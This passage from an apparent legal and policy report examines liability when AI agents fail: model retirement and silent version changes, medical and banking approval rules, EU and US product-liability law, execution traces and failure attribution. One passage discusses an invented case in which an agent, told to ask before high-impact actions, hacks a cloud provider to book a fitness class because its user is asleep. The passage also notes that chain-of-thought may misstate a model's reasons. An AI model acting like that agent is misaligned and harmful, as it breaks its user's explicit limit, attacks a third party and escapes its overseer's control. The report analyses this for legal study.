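| GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 | They go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

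For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave half the notice it promises under its general rule and stated no reason. Google can replace a model even faster. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it was now sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stable version released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A failed request and a rerouted one carry different risks. If requests to the warming model had failed, the agent would probably have had no plan, and the compressors would have stayed on. If the supplier had rerouted them, the agent would have carried on with a model that nobody at the warehouse had tested. This can happen even with a name like gemini-2.5-pro, which looks pinned to one version but works like an alias when that version is retired, sending requests to another model.

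### Most software changes late

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what software makers do when a model is about to be shut down. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store code, for changes that moved a program off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and analysed the timing of 3,933 changes. After correcting for false matches with a hand-checked sample, Kim estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after that date.

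Only some late changes indicate a broken product. In the hand-checked sample, 40% of the late changes repaired software in use, 45% looked like planned work, and most of the rest tidied model lists. Some of the programs may have had no users. The search also missed every project that never moved off its retired model.

Longer notice seems to reduce late changes, but it is only part of the explanation. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut down its Assistants API, a service for building agents, only about 14% of changes were late. For models that Anthropic withdrew with 60 to 114 days' notice, between 79% and 98% were late. However, 97% of changes were also late for a preview version of GPT-4 that had six months' notice. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones, and projects that had been through one retirement were just as likely to be late for the next.

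In about 8% of the genuine changes, the program had hidden the failure. For example, one app for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An agent would have the same fault if it reused its last warming estimate whenever a call failed, and the warehouse would receive a plan that looked normal. Some developers learned of a retirement only from the error message. Kim points out that email notices go to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor.

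### Better on average, worse at one job

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how a customer's results change when only the model version changes. They ran 900 test items on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeating each item 50 times on each model with the same settings. They counted an item as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels, they almost never found such a change.

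Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three sets of items:

| Items | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 knowledge questions | +2.3 points | 41 | 25 |
| 100 hard mathematics problems | +7.3 points | 17 | 6 |
| 300 tests of following instructions | +1.9 points | 34 | 25 |

A customer whose work resembled one of the 25 knowledge questions would have been worse off after an upgrade that looked like an improvement. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so the shares would be smaller for easy, routine work.

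The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score for following instructions by 3.9 points under strict marking, and by 0.04 points when the markers ignored superficial differences in format. A person reading the reply might not notice these differences in format, but an agent's program can reject or misread a number in the wrong format.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that predict which answers an update will break in small open models, such as low confidence in the new answer. The best sign varied with the task and the pair of versions. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly helped in one of the cases they describe, by 1.8 points, but in others discarding correct new answers cancelled most of the benefit. The method also needs the old model to be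 running, so it stops working once that model is retired.

### The same name on a different day

Model performance has changed sharply between versions before. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) notes that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. A report from that year that names only "GPT-4" could refer to either version.

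An alias keeps the same name when the model behind it changes. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. They tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed.

Several studies report changes even under pinned names, although pinning should prevent them. Anthropic's documentation describes its Claude 4.6 names as fixed, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that the model behind one of them began refusing two veterinary questions and changed how often it reasoned at length before answering. The paper concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The supplier also runs software around them, which customers cannot pin.

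There is still little evidence for changes of this kind. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a pinned GPT-4o version in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May disappeared in all eight June runs. The study attributes this to a silent update, but it is a single case and the study inferred the cause from the results. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. That could be chance, because a model can write different code for the same request.

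A deployer that pins a model version removes the largest source of change but still needs to repeat its tests from time to time. For the cold store, one of those tests should cover a room of chilled fish.

### Approval for a version and a use

In regulated work, an organisation usually approves a particular version of a model for a particular job. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that radiology practices keep an inventory of each model's version, intended purpose and local test results. It also says manufacturers should notify customers before deploying a new version. The document says it is not meant to serve as a legal standard of care, but it cites an Arizona judge who thought such guidelines useful in determining one.

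Reviews of other medical uses give similar advice. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends that laboratories reassess performance after any substantive model update. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer models generally scored higher, but results varied so much that a recent release date did not guarantee quality. It suggests that hospitals freeze a version and test again before upgrading.

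In *Legal Frameworks for Governing Generalist and Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, Sarangi and Datta (2026) extend this approach to agents. They argue that legal assessment should cover the whole configured deployment, including which models and versions are in use, what each may do, and how the hospital monitors them. They divide accountability for the deployment into five layers.

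Their example is a hypothetical chest CT scan that shows a lung nodule nobody was looking for. The orchestrator retrieves a superseded edition of a follow-up guideline. Some controls work, others fail or miss the error, and responsibility is spread across the layers. The table applies their requirements to the case.

| Layer | What it requires | What to ask about the old guideline |
|---|---|---|
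| Data | Known and permitted sources, with access logs | Why was the old edition still in the collection, and did it carry a warning? |
| Model | A version-specific statement of intended use, with local testing | Did the models that found and measured the nodule work as approved? |
| Orchestration | Limits on what the orchestrator may retrieve and call | Did any rule make it check the edition? |
| Clinical use | A clinician with the time, information and authority to overrule the output | Could the radiologist see which edition the advice came from? |
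| Institution and lifecycle | A named owner, monitoring, and fresh approval after changes | Whose job was it to remove old guidelines? |

Editions of the same guideline can differ considerably. The Fleischner Society's 2005 guideline recommended another scan after a year for a low-risk patient with a 5 mm solid nodule, while the 2017 edition recommends no routine follow-up. An agent using the old edition would send this patient for an unnecessary scan. In other cases, an outdated guideline could delay a scan that the patient needs.

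The outdated part in the CT case was a document, so a hospital that tracked only model versions would have missed the problem. Every model could have been current and correctly approved.

Sarangi and Datta propose that each party's responsibility should depend on its control over the risk, what it said about the system, and its ability to prevent the harm. Under their framework, a radiologist who saw only "repeat scan in 12 months" is less responsible than the hospital that left the old guideline in the collection. They proposed the framework in an editorial, and nobody has tested it in court. It identifies the decisions and evidence to examine, but doesn't explain how to divide a payment when there are five partial failures.

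### Change control plans and bank models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some future changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

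Such a plan could cover an agent that chooses from a short list of models. Choosing among three models at each of four steps gives 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences, which a manufacturer could test. But if a supplier adds models to the agent's catalogue every month, the plan could not cover them, because nobody can describe and test a model that does not exist yet. The agent's choice of a new model could then by itself take the device outside its authorisation.

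A medical device manufacturer could lose access to a retired model before it has permission to use the replacement. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days of review time, but the provider of a hosted model may give only 60 days' notice of retirement. A change control plan that names likely successors or a contract for longer access would reduce this risk.

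American banks have a similar tradition. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and validate each for its purpose. They also warned that a sound model can still cause losses if a bank misuses it, as the warehouse's agent misused the warming model.

In April 2026, the regulators replaced that guidance with a more flexible version that leaves out generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these are new and changing quickly. The new version would therefore cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not a bank's loan agent that calls it. If the agent uses a scoring model validated for car loans to assess a mortgage, the bank has gone beyond the model's approved use even though no employee chose to. The bank could prevent this with a software rule that limits each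 model to its approved uses.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that an organisation should suspend an agent as soon as the supplier releases a new version of its underlying model, and test the agent again before reinstating it. The rule allows no exceptions for the two highest-risk tiers. It suits an agent that can injure people, but it would also require a warehouse whose pinned model has not changed to stop a working system because of a release that the agent does not use.

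### Three routes to the same spoiled salmon

Suppose the warehouse buys its agent in January 2027. On 1 June, the developer of the warming model releases version 3 and announces that it will retire version 2 on 1 December. On Saturday 16 October, the agent stops the cooling for six hours and the salmon spoils. The importer sues in the spring of 2028. The wrong estimate could have come about in three ways.

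In the first case, the warehouse pinned version 2, whose estimates for chilled goods are too optimistic. The warehouse received the notice in June and decided to wait until December. In the second case, the system provider built the agent around an alias. The warehouse tested the agent in January, when the alias pointed to version 2, which here handled chilled fish well. In September the developer redirected the alias to version 3, which is better on average but worse for chilled fish. In the third case, the system provider's catalogue held both versions, and the orchestrator picked the flawed version 2 because it was cheaper.

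| | Kept after notice | Redirected alias | Uncleaned catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the change? | The warehouse, which chose to wait | The model developer | The system provider, which kept the list |
| Who knew? | The warehouse knew of the retirement, but perhaps not of the flaw | The developer knew of the switch, but not of the salmon | The developer knew version 2 was deprecated, and the provider could have looked it up |
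| Who could have prevented the harm? | The warehouse by upgrading, or the developer by explaining the flaw | The developer by giving notice, the provider by pinning, or the warehouse by testing again | The provider by removing version 2 or restricting its use |

The first case looks worst for the warehouse, but much depends on what the notice contained. A retirement notice usually gives a date and a replacement. In its notice, Anthropic describes deprecated models as "no longer recommended" and says it generally retires models because it needs capacity for new ones. A customer who reads that has no reason to think the old version is dangerous. If the developer had written that version 2 overestimates how long chilled goods stay cold, the warehouse would find it very hard to defend waiting until December.

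In the second case, the developer made the change but could not test every customer's use. It could still have announced the switch a month ahead and kept version 2 available in the meantime. The system provider chose an alias for a job in which a wrong number can destroy stock. That choice is harder to excuse when the supplier advises against using the alias for business.

Situations like the third case already occur. In November 2026, Microsoft's router still offered a GPT-4o version that OpenAI had deprecated on its own platform the month before. Deprecation does not make the version unsafe, and Microsoft can set its own schedule. But a catalogue can stay out of date only if nobody checks it, and checking takes little effort. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form, and Anthropic lets customers export a list of the models each of their keys has used. These tools would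 not have identified a flawed model that nobody had deprecated, so the catalogue would also need to record that version 2 was suitable only for frozen goods.

### EU rules on updates and modification

The importer could not claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which compensates only individuals and does not cover goods used purely for business. Suppose instead that one box of salmon reached a shop and made a customer ill.

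A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, and it covers updates by another company that the manufacturer authorises or consents to.

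This helps the customer most in the case of the redirected alias, because the developer made the change itself and so could not rely on version 2 having been safe in January. The system provider also risks liability. A company that builds its product around an alias has arguably consented to every version the alias ever points to, but it would have consented to much less if it had pinned a version.

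The outcome is less certain in the case of the delayed upgrade. A product does not become defective just because its maker later releases a better one. The customer would have to show that version 2 was unsafe or lacked a necessary safety update. The developer would reply that it had supplied the update and the warehouse had not installed it. The directive's recitals support that reply when an owner ignores an update, but the drafters seem to have been thinking of a product in the owner's possession. Version 2 ran on the developer's computers, and the developer kept selling access to it for four months after releasing the correction. A court could reasonably find that the developer had kept control of version 2 throughout.

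If version 2 was never removed from the catalogue, the customer may not need the rules on updates. The agent was arguably defective from the start if version 2 was already listed in January with no limit on its use. If version 2's flaw was discovered only in June, however, the failure to remove that version could count as a missing safety update.

A substantial modification can also make another company liable as the manufacturer, if that company makes the change outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the product or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. An integrator that replaced the warming model and resold the agent would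 probably be liable as the manufacturer. It is less clear whether the warehouse would be if it replaced the model only for its own use.

The AI Act has its own definition of "substantial modification", which will matter once the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A hospital that makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

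This definition is hard to apply when an agent can choose freely among models. If the provider assessed a list of five models, using any one of them does not modify the system. If new models are added to the list automatically, as with Microsoft's router, each addition is a change made after the assessment, even though the product keeps its name. A provider that used such a router in a high-risk system would be safer restricting the router to models the provider had assessed.

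### American duties to warn after a sale

Many American states require sellers to warn customers about some dangers that they discover after the sale. The usual statement of the rule is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of case law. A seller must warn if a reasonable seller would. That depends on whether:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk
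- it can identify the people to warn, who probably do not know of the risk
- it can reach them and they can act on the warning
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden.

States apply the rule differently, and some limit it to defects that existed at the time of sale. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product, but a claimant can argue ordinary negligence instead.

The test was written for goods like lathes and cars, whose makers often do not know who owns them now. A model supplier knows which accounts used version 2 this week and can email their holders at almost no cost. Once it learned that version 2 misjudges chilled goods, it would therefore struggle to argue that a warning was impractical. It might not know about the warehouse, because its customer is the system provider, but it could ask the provider to pass the warning on.

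A retirement notice would probably not satisfy the duty to warn, since it need not mention any danger. The duty does not usually require a recall either. Under section 11 of the same *Restatement*, a seller is liable over a recall only if it fails to carry out one that a statute or regulator requires, or if it starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. The developer could therefore meet its duty by describing the flaw clearly and leaving version 2 online until December. This rule is generous to the developer of a hosted model, who could withdraw the dangerous version in minutes.

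### When nobody can run the old model

By the time the importer sues in 2028, the developer has retired version 2. The importer's expert tries to rerun it with the same pallet weights and outside temperature to see whether the suggestion is again six hours, but the request returns an error.

The model may still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated access after a shutdown. Neither arrangement gives an outsider like the importer a right to run the model. Even with the weights, an expert would need the surrounding software and settings as they were on 16 October, because these can also change a model's behaviour.

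A single rerun would prove little in any case. If version 2 gave the dangerous answer 2% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 tries would be:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Even if an expert ran the model 50 times and never saw the error, the model could still have made it. Testing version 3 instead would be less reliable, since Xu and Wu's results show that a successor can behave differently on the item in dispute.

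American courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have preserved once it could anticipate a lawsuit. The developer may have known nothing about the salmon when it retired version 2 on a date it had announced six months earlier. Courts have not settled whether a routine retirement can breach the duty to preserve evidence, or whether "evidence" includes a working model as well as the records of what it did. An importer that wrote to the developer in the 46 days between the loss and the retirement would be in a much stronger position.

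The new EU directive gives the customer who fell ill somewhat more help. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply. The text does not settle whether a developer has to restore a retired model, or whether deleting the weights before the claim counts as a failure to disclose. If a court excuses a developer because it has deleted the weights, short retirement periods would protect suppliers from claims. Otherwise, suppliers might have to keep every version in working order for the ten years in which a claim is normally possible.

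## Records of a run and proof of what caused the harm

Once a developer has retired a model, a court has to rely mainly on records of what the model did. In a negligence claim over the spoiled salmon, the importer would have to show which step of the run went wrong and which company is responsible for the component that took it. It would also have to show but-for causation, meaning that the fish would probably not have spoiled if that step had gone right. If the warming estimate was wrong, but the orchestrator never read it and would have stopped the cooling for six hours anyway, the mistake by the company behind the estimate did not cause the loss.

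An execution trace records a run, and its value as evidence depends on what it contains. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs with unusually full traces. Each trace gives the task and the system's configuration. For every step, it gives the agent that acted, everything that agent received, what it produced and its raw exchanges with tools. They designed these traces for debugging, and a legal claim also needs the exact model version, the company behind each component, and any permission or approval for the action. Srinivasan would require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it.

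### A trace with a gap

The trace below comes from a new version of the cold-store run, in which the agent looks up the goods and asks a refrigeration consultant's agent for the warming estimate. The consultant's agent passes the task to a third company's agent.

| Step | Component and version | Input | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator 4.1 | "Cut the weekend's bill, no spoiled stock" | Requests for a price forecast and a warming estimate | The manager gave the task |
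| 2 | Price model, pinned version of 3 May 2027 | Market data | Prices peak on Saturday from 18:00 to midnight | None required |
| 3 | Handoff to consultant's agent 2.0 | "How long will chilled salmon keep without cooling?", with pallet weights | Task accepted | The warehouse had connected this agent |
| 4 | Handoff to third company's agent, version unknown | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
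| 5 | Reply from consultant's agent 2.0 | Not recorded | "6 hours" | Orchestrator accepted it as a valid number |
| 6 | Compressor control 1.7 | Off from 18:00 to midnight | Compressors off | None required |

The consultant received the word "chilled", but an unsafe number came back. The consultant's agent may have left out "chilled" when it delegated the task, or cut a condition such as "if frozen" from the reply. Or the third company's agent may have received the full question and still used a model meant for frozen goods. The importer cannot tell from this trace which company made the mistake.

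### How well software finds the failed step

Long traces take people a long time to read. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 184 failed runs, which took 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. The experts looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The resulting benchmark, Who&When, tests whether AI can do the same job. In 2025, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2%.

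Results have improved much since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how an error spread through the run before deciding what caused the failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has the best step score on the part of Who&When that comes from automatically assembled teams of agents. Chen and colleagues tested an AI agent that searches their fuller traces, then also let it rerun parts of the failed system.

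| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system (58 runs) | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams (126 runs) | *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' collection (220 runs) | Search of full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same collection | Search plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

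*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, when simply asked, identified the agent responsible for the failure in 82% of hand-built runs. However, the paper's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 runs. The study also found that small models' internal activity often indicated the failed step even when their answers did not, so better methods may raise these scores.

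Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) located 90.9% of errors that researchers had inserted into runs, but only 27.1% of natural failures in Chen and colleagues' collection. High scores can also come from shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each of three benchmarks, a predictor that never checked one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1.

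Missing records make it harder to find what caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the configuration from their traces, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the agent responsible and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step. Handoff records seem especially useful. The method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated content back through the run. It found the exact step more often than the ten methods it was compared with, while reading far less text. Early mistakes, like the one in the cold store, are also hard to find. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, software located 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third.

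These scores also depend on a rule about whom to blame. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame a later component if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Suppose the consultant's agent dropped the word "chilled", and the orchestrator was supposed to check every estimate against the goods. Zhang and colleagues would blame the consultant's agent, while Chen and colleagues would blame the orchestrator. A court does not have to choose, because both companies can be liable for the same loss. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that searching for a single faulty step is often ill-posed.

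### What this accuracy would mean in court

A civil claimant normally has to show that something is more likely than not. On the hand-built runs, Liao and colleagues' method finds the exact step about eight times as often as random guessing. But it is wrong two times out of three, so its output alone could not prove which step failed.

The 74% accuracy for naming the agent is above one half, but it is an average over failed research tasks, and nobody has shown that it holds for refrigeration. Naming the agent also doesn't settle which company is answerable, because one company may have built the agent, another trained its model and a third set its permissions. American federal judges consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence, so the defendant's lawyers would certainly raise this one.

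The software could still save an expert a lot of reading. On another set of natural failures, with about nine steps per run, Duan and colleagues' method put the faulty step among its top three candidates 78% of the time. An expert could start with those three and use the records to explain why one of them caused the loss.

Sometimes the records will not show what caused the harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes, and warns that combining several AI readers does not by itself make their conclusion reliable. This is sensible advice for engineers, but in court a claimant who has the burden of proof loses if the cause stays unresolved.

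### Why a rerun can mislead

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a transcript. They propose restoring the system to the moment before the suspected mistake, changing only that mistake, and letting the run continue. In the salmon case, an expert would restore the run just before step 5, replace "6 hours" with a correct estimate, and see whether the agent still switched off the compressors.

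It is difficult to ensure that the restored system matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random. They then restored each state and continued the run with fixed rules in place of a language model. Although the saved files were identical, the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The files did not record the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched.

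In all 24 cases, the five restored copies agreed with one another, even when they all differed from the original. An expert witness who reruns the cold-store agent five times and gets the same answer each time may therefore have reproduced the same error five times. The test was small and the differences never changed the final result, so it does not show how often a rerun would mislead a court. A language model adds further variation, and exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a supplier's computers.

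If exact replay is unavailable, an expert can run both versions many times and compare how often the harm occurs. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a company's causal contribution as the difference between two probabilities:

κ = P(harm in the run as it was) − P(harm without that company's contribution)

This number does not directly answer the legal question. Suppose the fish spoils in 30 of 1,000 reruns with the consultant's estimate and in 10 of 1,000 with a correct one. Then κ is only 0.02, which looks trivial. But the court already knows that the fish spoiled. If a correct estimate never makes things worse, the probability that the wrong estimate was the cause is:

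(0.03 − 0.01) / 0.03 ≈ 0.67

Some courts decide whether exposure to a substance more likely than not caused a disease by asking whether it more than doubled the risk.

### The agent's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought looks like direct evidence of why they acted. IMDA's working group discussed an invented case in which a user, Alice, tells her agent to ask before it does anything high-impact. At midnight, the agent needs her details to book a fitness class but cannot open the file that contains them, so it hacks the cloud provider that stores the file. In its chain of thought, the agent writes that the hack is high-impact and that it would normally ask, but that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up.

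If that text is accurate, it helps Alice. It suggests that a better-worded instruction would have made no difference, because the agent had identified the instruction and disregarded it. Attention would then shift to the companies that trained the model and built the agent. However, the group noted that such explanations are statistical language output and may leave out or misstate steps in the model's decision.

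The discussion paper cites research on both sides. Barez and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), argue that models can give plausible reasons that differ from what drove their answers, for example by not mentioning a hint that influenced them. The evaluator METR responded to such concerns in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), arguing that when a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, the text usually reveals a good deal about how the model did it.

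The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest how a court might treat Alice's case. Breaking into a server takes many difficult steps, so the agent's notes on how it got in are probably informative. But the agent could have written its short justification for not waking Alice whatever the real cause was. An expert could test that justification by restoring the run and telling the agent that Alice is awake. If the agent hacks the server just as often, her being asleep was probably not the reason.

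The full text will often be unavailable. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that many proprietary models do not expose their reasoning, so an outside investigator can look for causes only in the observable record. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation the user asks for afterwards, such as the "confession" in the PocketOS case.

### Better records and the objections to them

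Hu and colleagues want developers to plan for such evidence when they design a system. The records they propose would show which component depends on which, which company is responsible for each component, and what each company knew or should have known before the harm. A company's share of responsibility would depend on how much it contributed to the harm and whether it could have foreseen it.

An example from Hu and colleagues shows how hard it is to prove what caused a failure. Software that monitored web-browsing agents learned that runs with a badly aimed search query had about a 51% risk of failing. Hu and colleagues attribute that query to a developer who had not specified where the agent could search. But the software had learned only that such queries tend to come before failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would object that nobody had corrected the query and checked whether the run then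 succeeded.

Shared formats would help with the simpler task of connecting records from different companies. Srinivasan points to OpenTelemetry, an open project with published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls. A shared format and a common task number could link the consultant's and the third company's records to the warehouse's. Srinivasan adds that logs also need verified agent identities, without which nobody can connect a harmful action to a developer. She argues that the main thing missing is a legal duty to use these tools.

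*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, lists cryptographically secured logs among the proposed remedies. These logs can reveal whether somebody altered an entry later, but not that an agent never recorded a handoff.

Record-keeping costs money, and Hu and colleagues accept that it may favour large companies. They reply that lack of trust is the main obstacle to using agents, and that good records would build trust. That may be true of the industry, but it doesn't help a small firm that has to pay for the records now. A more modest answer is to keep full records only for handoffs and for actions that are hard to reverse. In the sample trace, a few lines of text would fill the gap at step 4.

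Privacy is a more serious objection in hospitals. Xie and colleagues warn that agents already spread patient data across many systems, and a full log creates another copy. As a compromise, each company could keep its own messages and share only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each one. A court could then check that a message produced years later is genuine, provided the company had kept it.

Companies may also refuse to disclose trade secrets. IMDA's group expected claimants to struggle to obtain proprietary code, and some members thought it nearly impossible to pinpoint a fault in a trained model even with access. But the importer mostly needs the messages the companies exchanged, and a question about how long chilled salmon keeps is very unlikely to be a trade secret.

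### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Members of the Singapore group disagreed about whether agents need special rules of evidence. Some thought courts could adapt, as they have in other technical disputes, while others thought the imbalance of information was far greater than in those disputes. The group listed presumptions and record-keeping duties among the ideas for further study, and the EU has already adopted both.

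Suppose again that a customer fell ill from the salmon and is suing both the system provider and the consultant under the revised Product Liability Directive. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

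If the consultant has a record of step 4, the customer should get it. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the consultant never recorded the handoff, it has nothing to disclose, and the presumption of defect for withholding evidence probably does not apply. On its own, this rule would reward companies that keep poor records.

Article 10 partly corrects this. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, and an agent giving a dangerous number in answer to a question about chilled fish may qualify. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is *likely*.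 The directive's recitals say that claimants can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

With step 4 missing, these rules help the customer more against the system provider than against the consultant. If a court treats the outside agents as part of the provider's product, it doesn't matter which of them dropped the word "chilled". Against the consultant alone, the customer still has to show that the consultant's own agent was probably at fault. The consultant can argue that the third company is just as likely to have made the mistake.

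Hu and colleagues also refer to a presumption of fault in an EU AI Liability Directive. That directive was only a proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. With the postponement, these duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so they would not cover a run in October 2027. The cold-store agent is probably not high-risk anyway.

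Even if the Act's logging duties did apply, they might not be enough. The Act describes the purposes of logging in general terms and does not expressly require logs to include the full text of every handoff. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If the fish spoiled on 16 October 2028, a company could lawfully delete the log in mid-April 2029, before many claimants would have found a lawyer.

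The logging duty could still help the customer indirectly. According to the Product Liability Directive's recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging can be presumed defective. For a high-risk system, a missing logging function could therefore count against the manufacturer. The presumption is harder to apply to a system that can log but failed to record a particular handoff.

### Inference in common law

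The importer is a business, so it has to rely on contract and negligence. In a claim against the warehouse, it has an advantage that does not depend on the trace. At common law, a business that is paid to store goods and returns them spoiled usually has to explain what happened, and in English and Singapore law it has to prove that it took reasonable care. The gap at step 4 therefore mostly weakens the warehouse's case.

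The importer could try *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", against the other companies. A court may infer negligence when an accident would not ordinarily happen without it and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. In the classic English case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell on a passer-by from a merchant's upper window, and the passer-by did not have to show who had let go of it. The doctrine fits the sample trace poorly, because either the consultant or the third company could have made the mistake and neither controlled the whole exchange.

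In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a California court went further. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court allowed him to rely on the inference against all of them, which left them to explain what had happened. The importer also could not observe the handoff. But the medical staff had all been responsible for the same unconscious patient, whereas the third company may never have heard of the importer. Courts have also been reluctant to extend the case beyond such settings. In an American court, the importer might do better to demand the third company's records, which may show what it received at step 4 even though the warehouse's trace does not.

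## When an agent's act is charged to the person it acts for

Records can show what an AI agent did, but a claimant also needs a legal reason to treat the act as a particular person's or company's. Contract law provides one fairly readily, because agreement depends on what people appear to agree to, whatever they privately intend. A reason is harder to find for wrongs such as negligence and defamation, because liability usually depends on whether somebody behaved badly.

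### Contracts that no human read

Suppose the warehouse's agent, still trying to cut the electricity bill, orders 200 insulated pallet covers for $6,000. The supplier's software accepts the order. The manager never mentioned buying anything, and no human at either company sees the messages until Monday.

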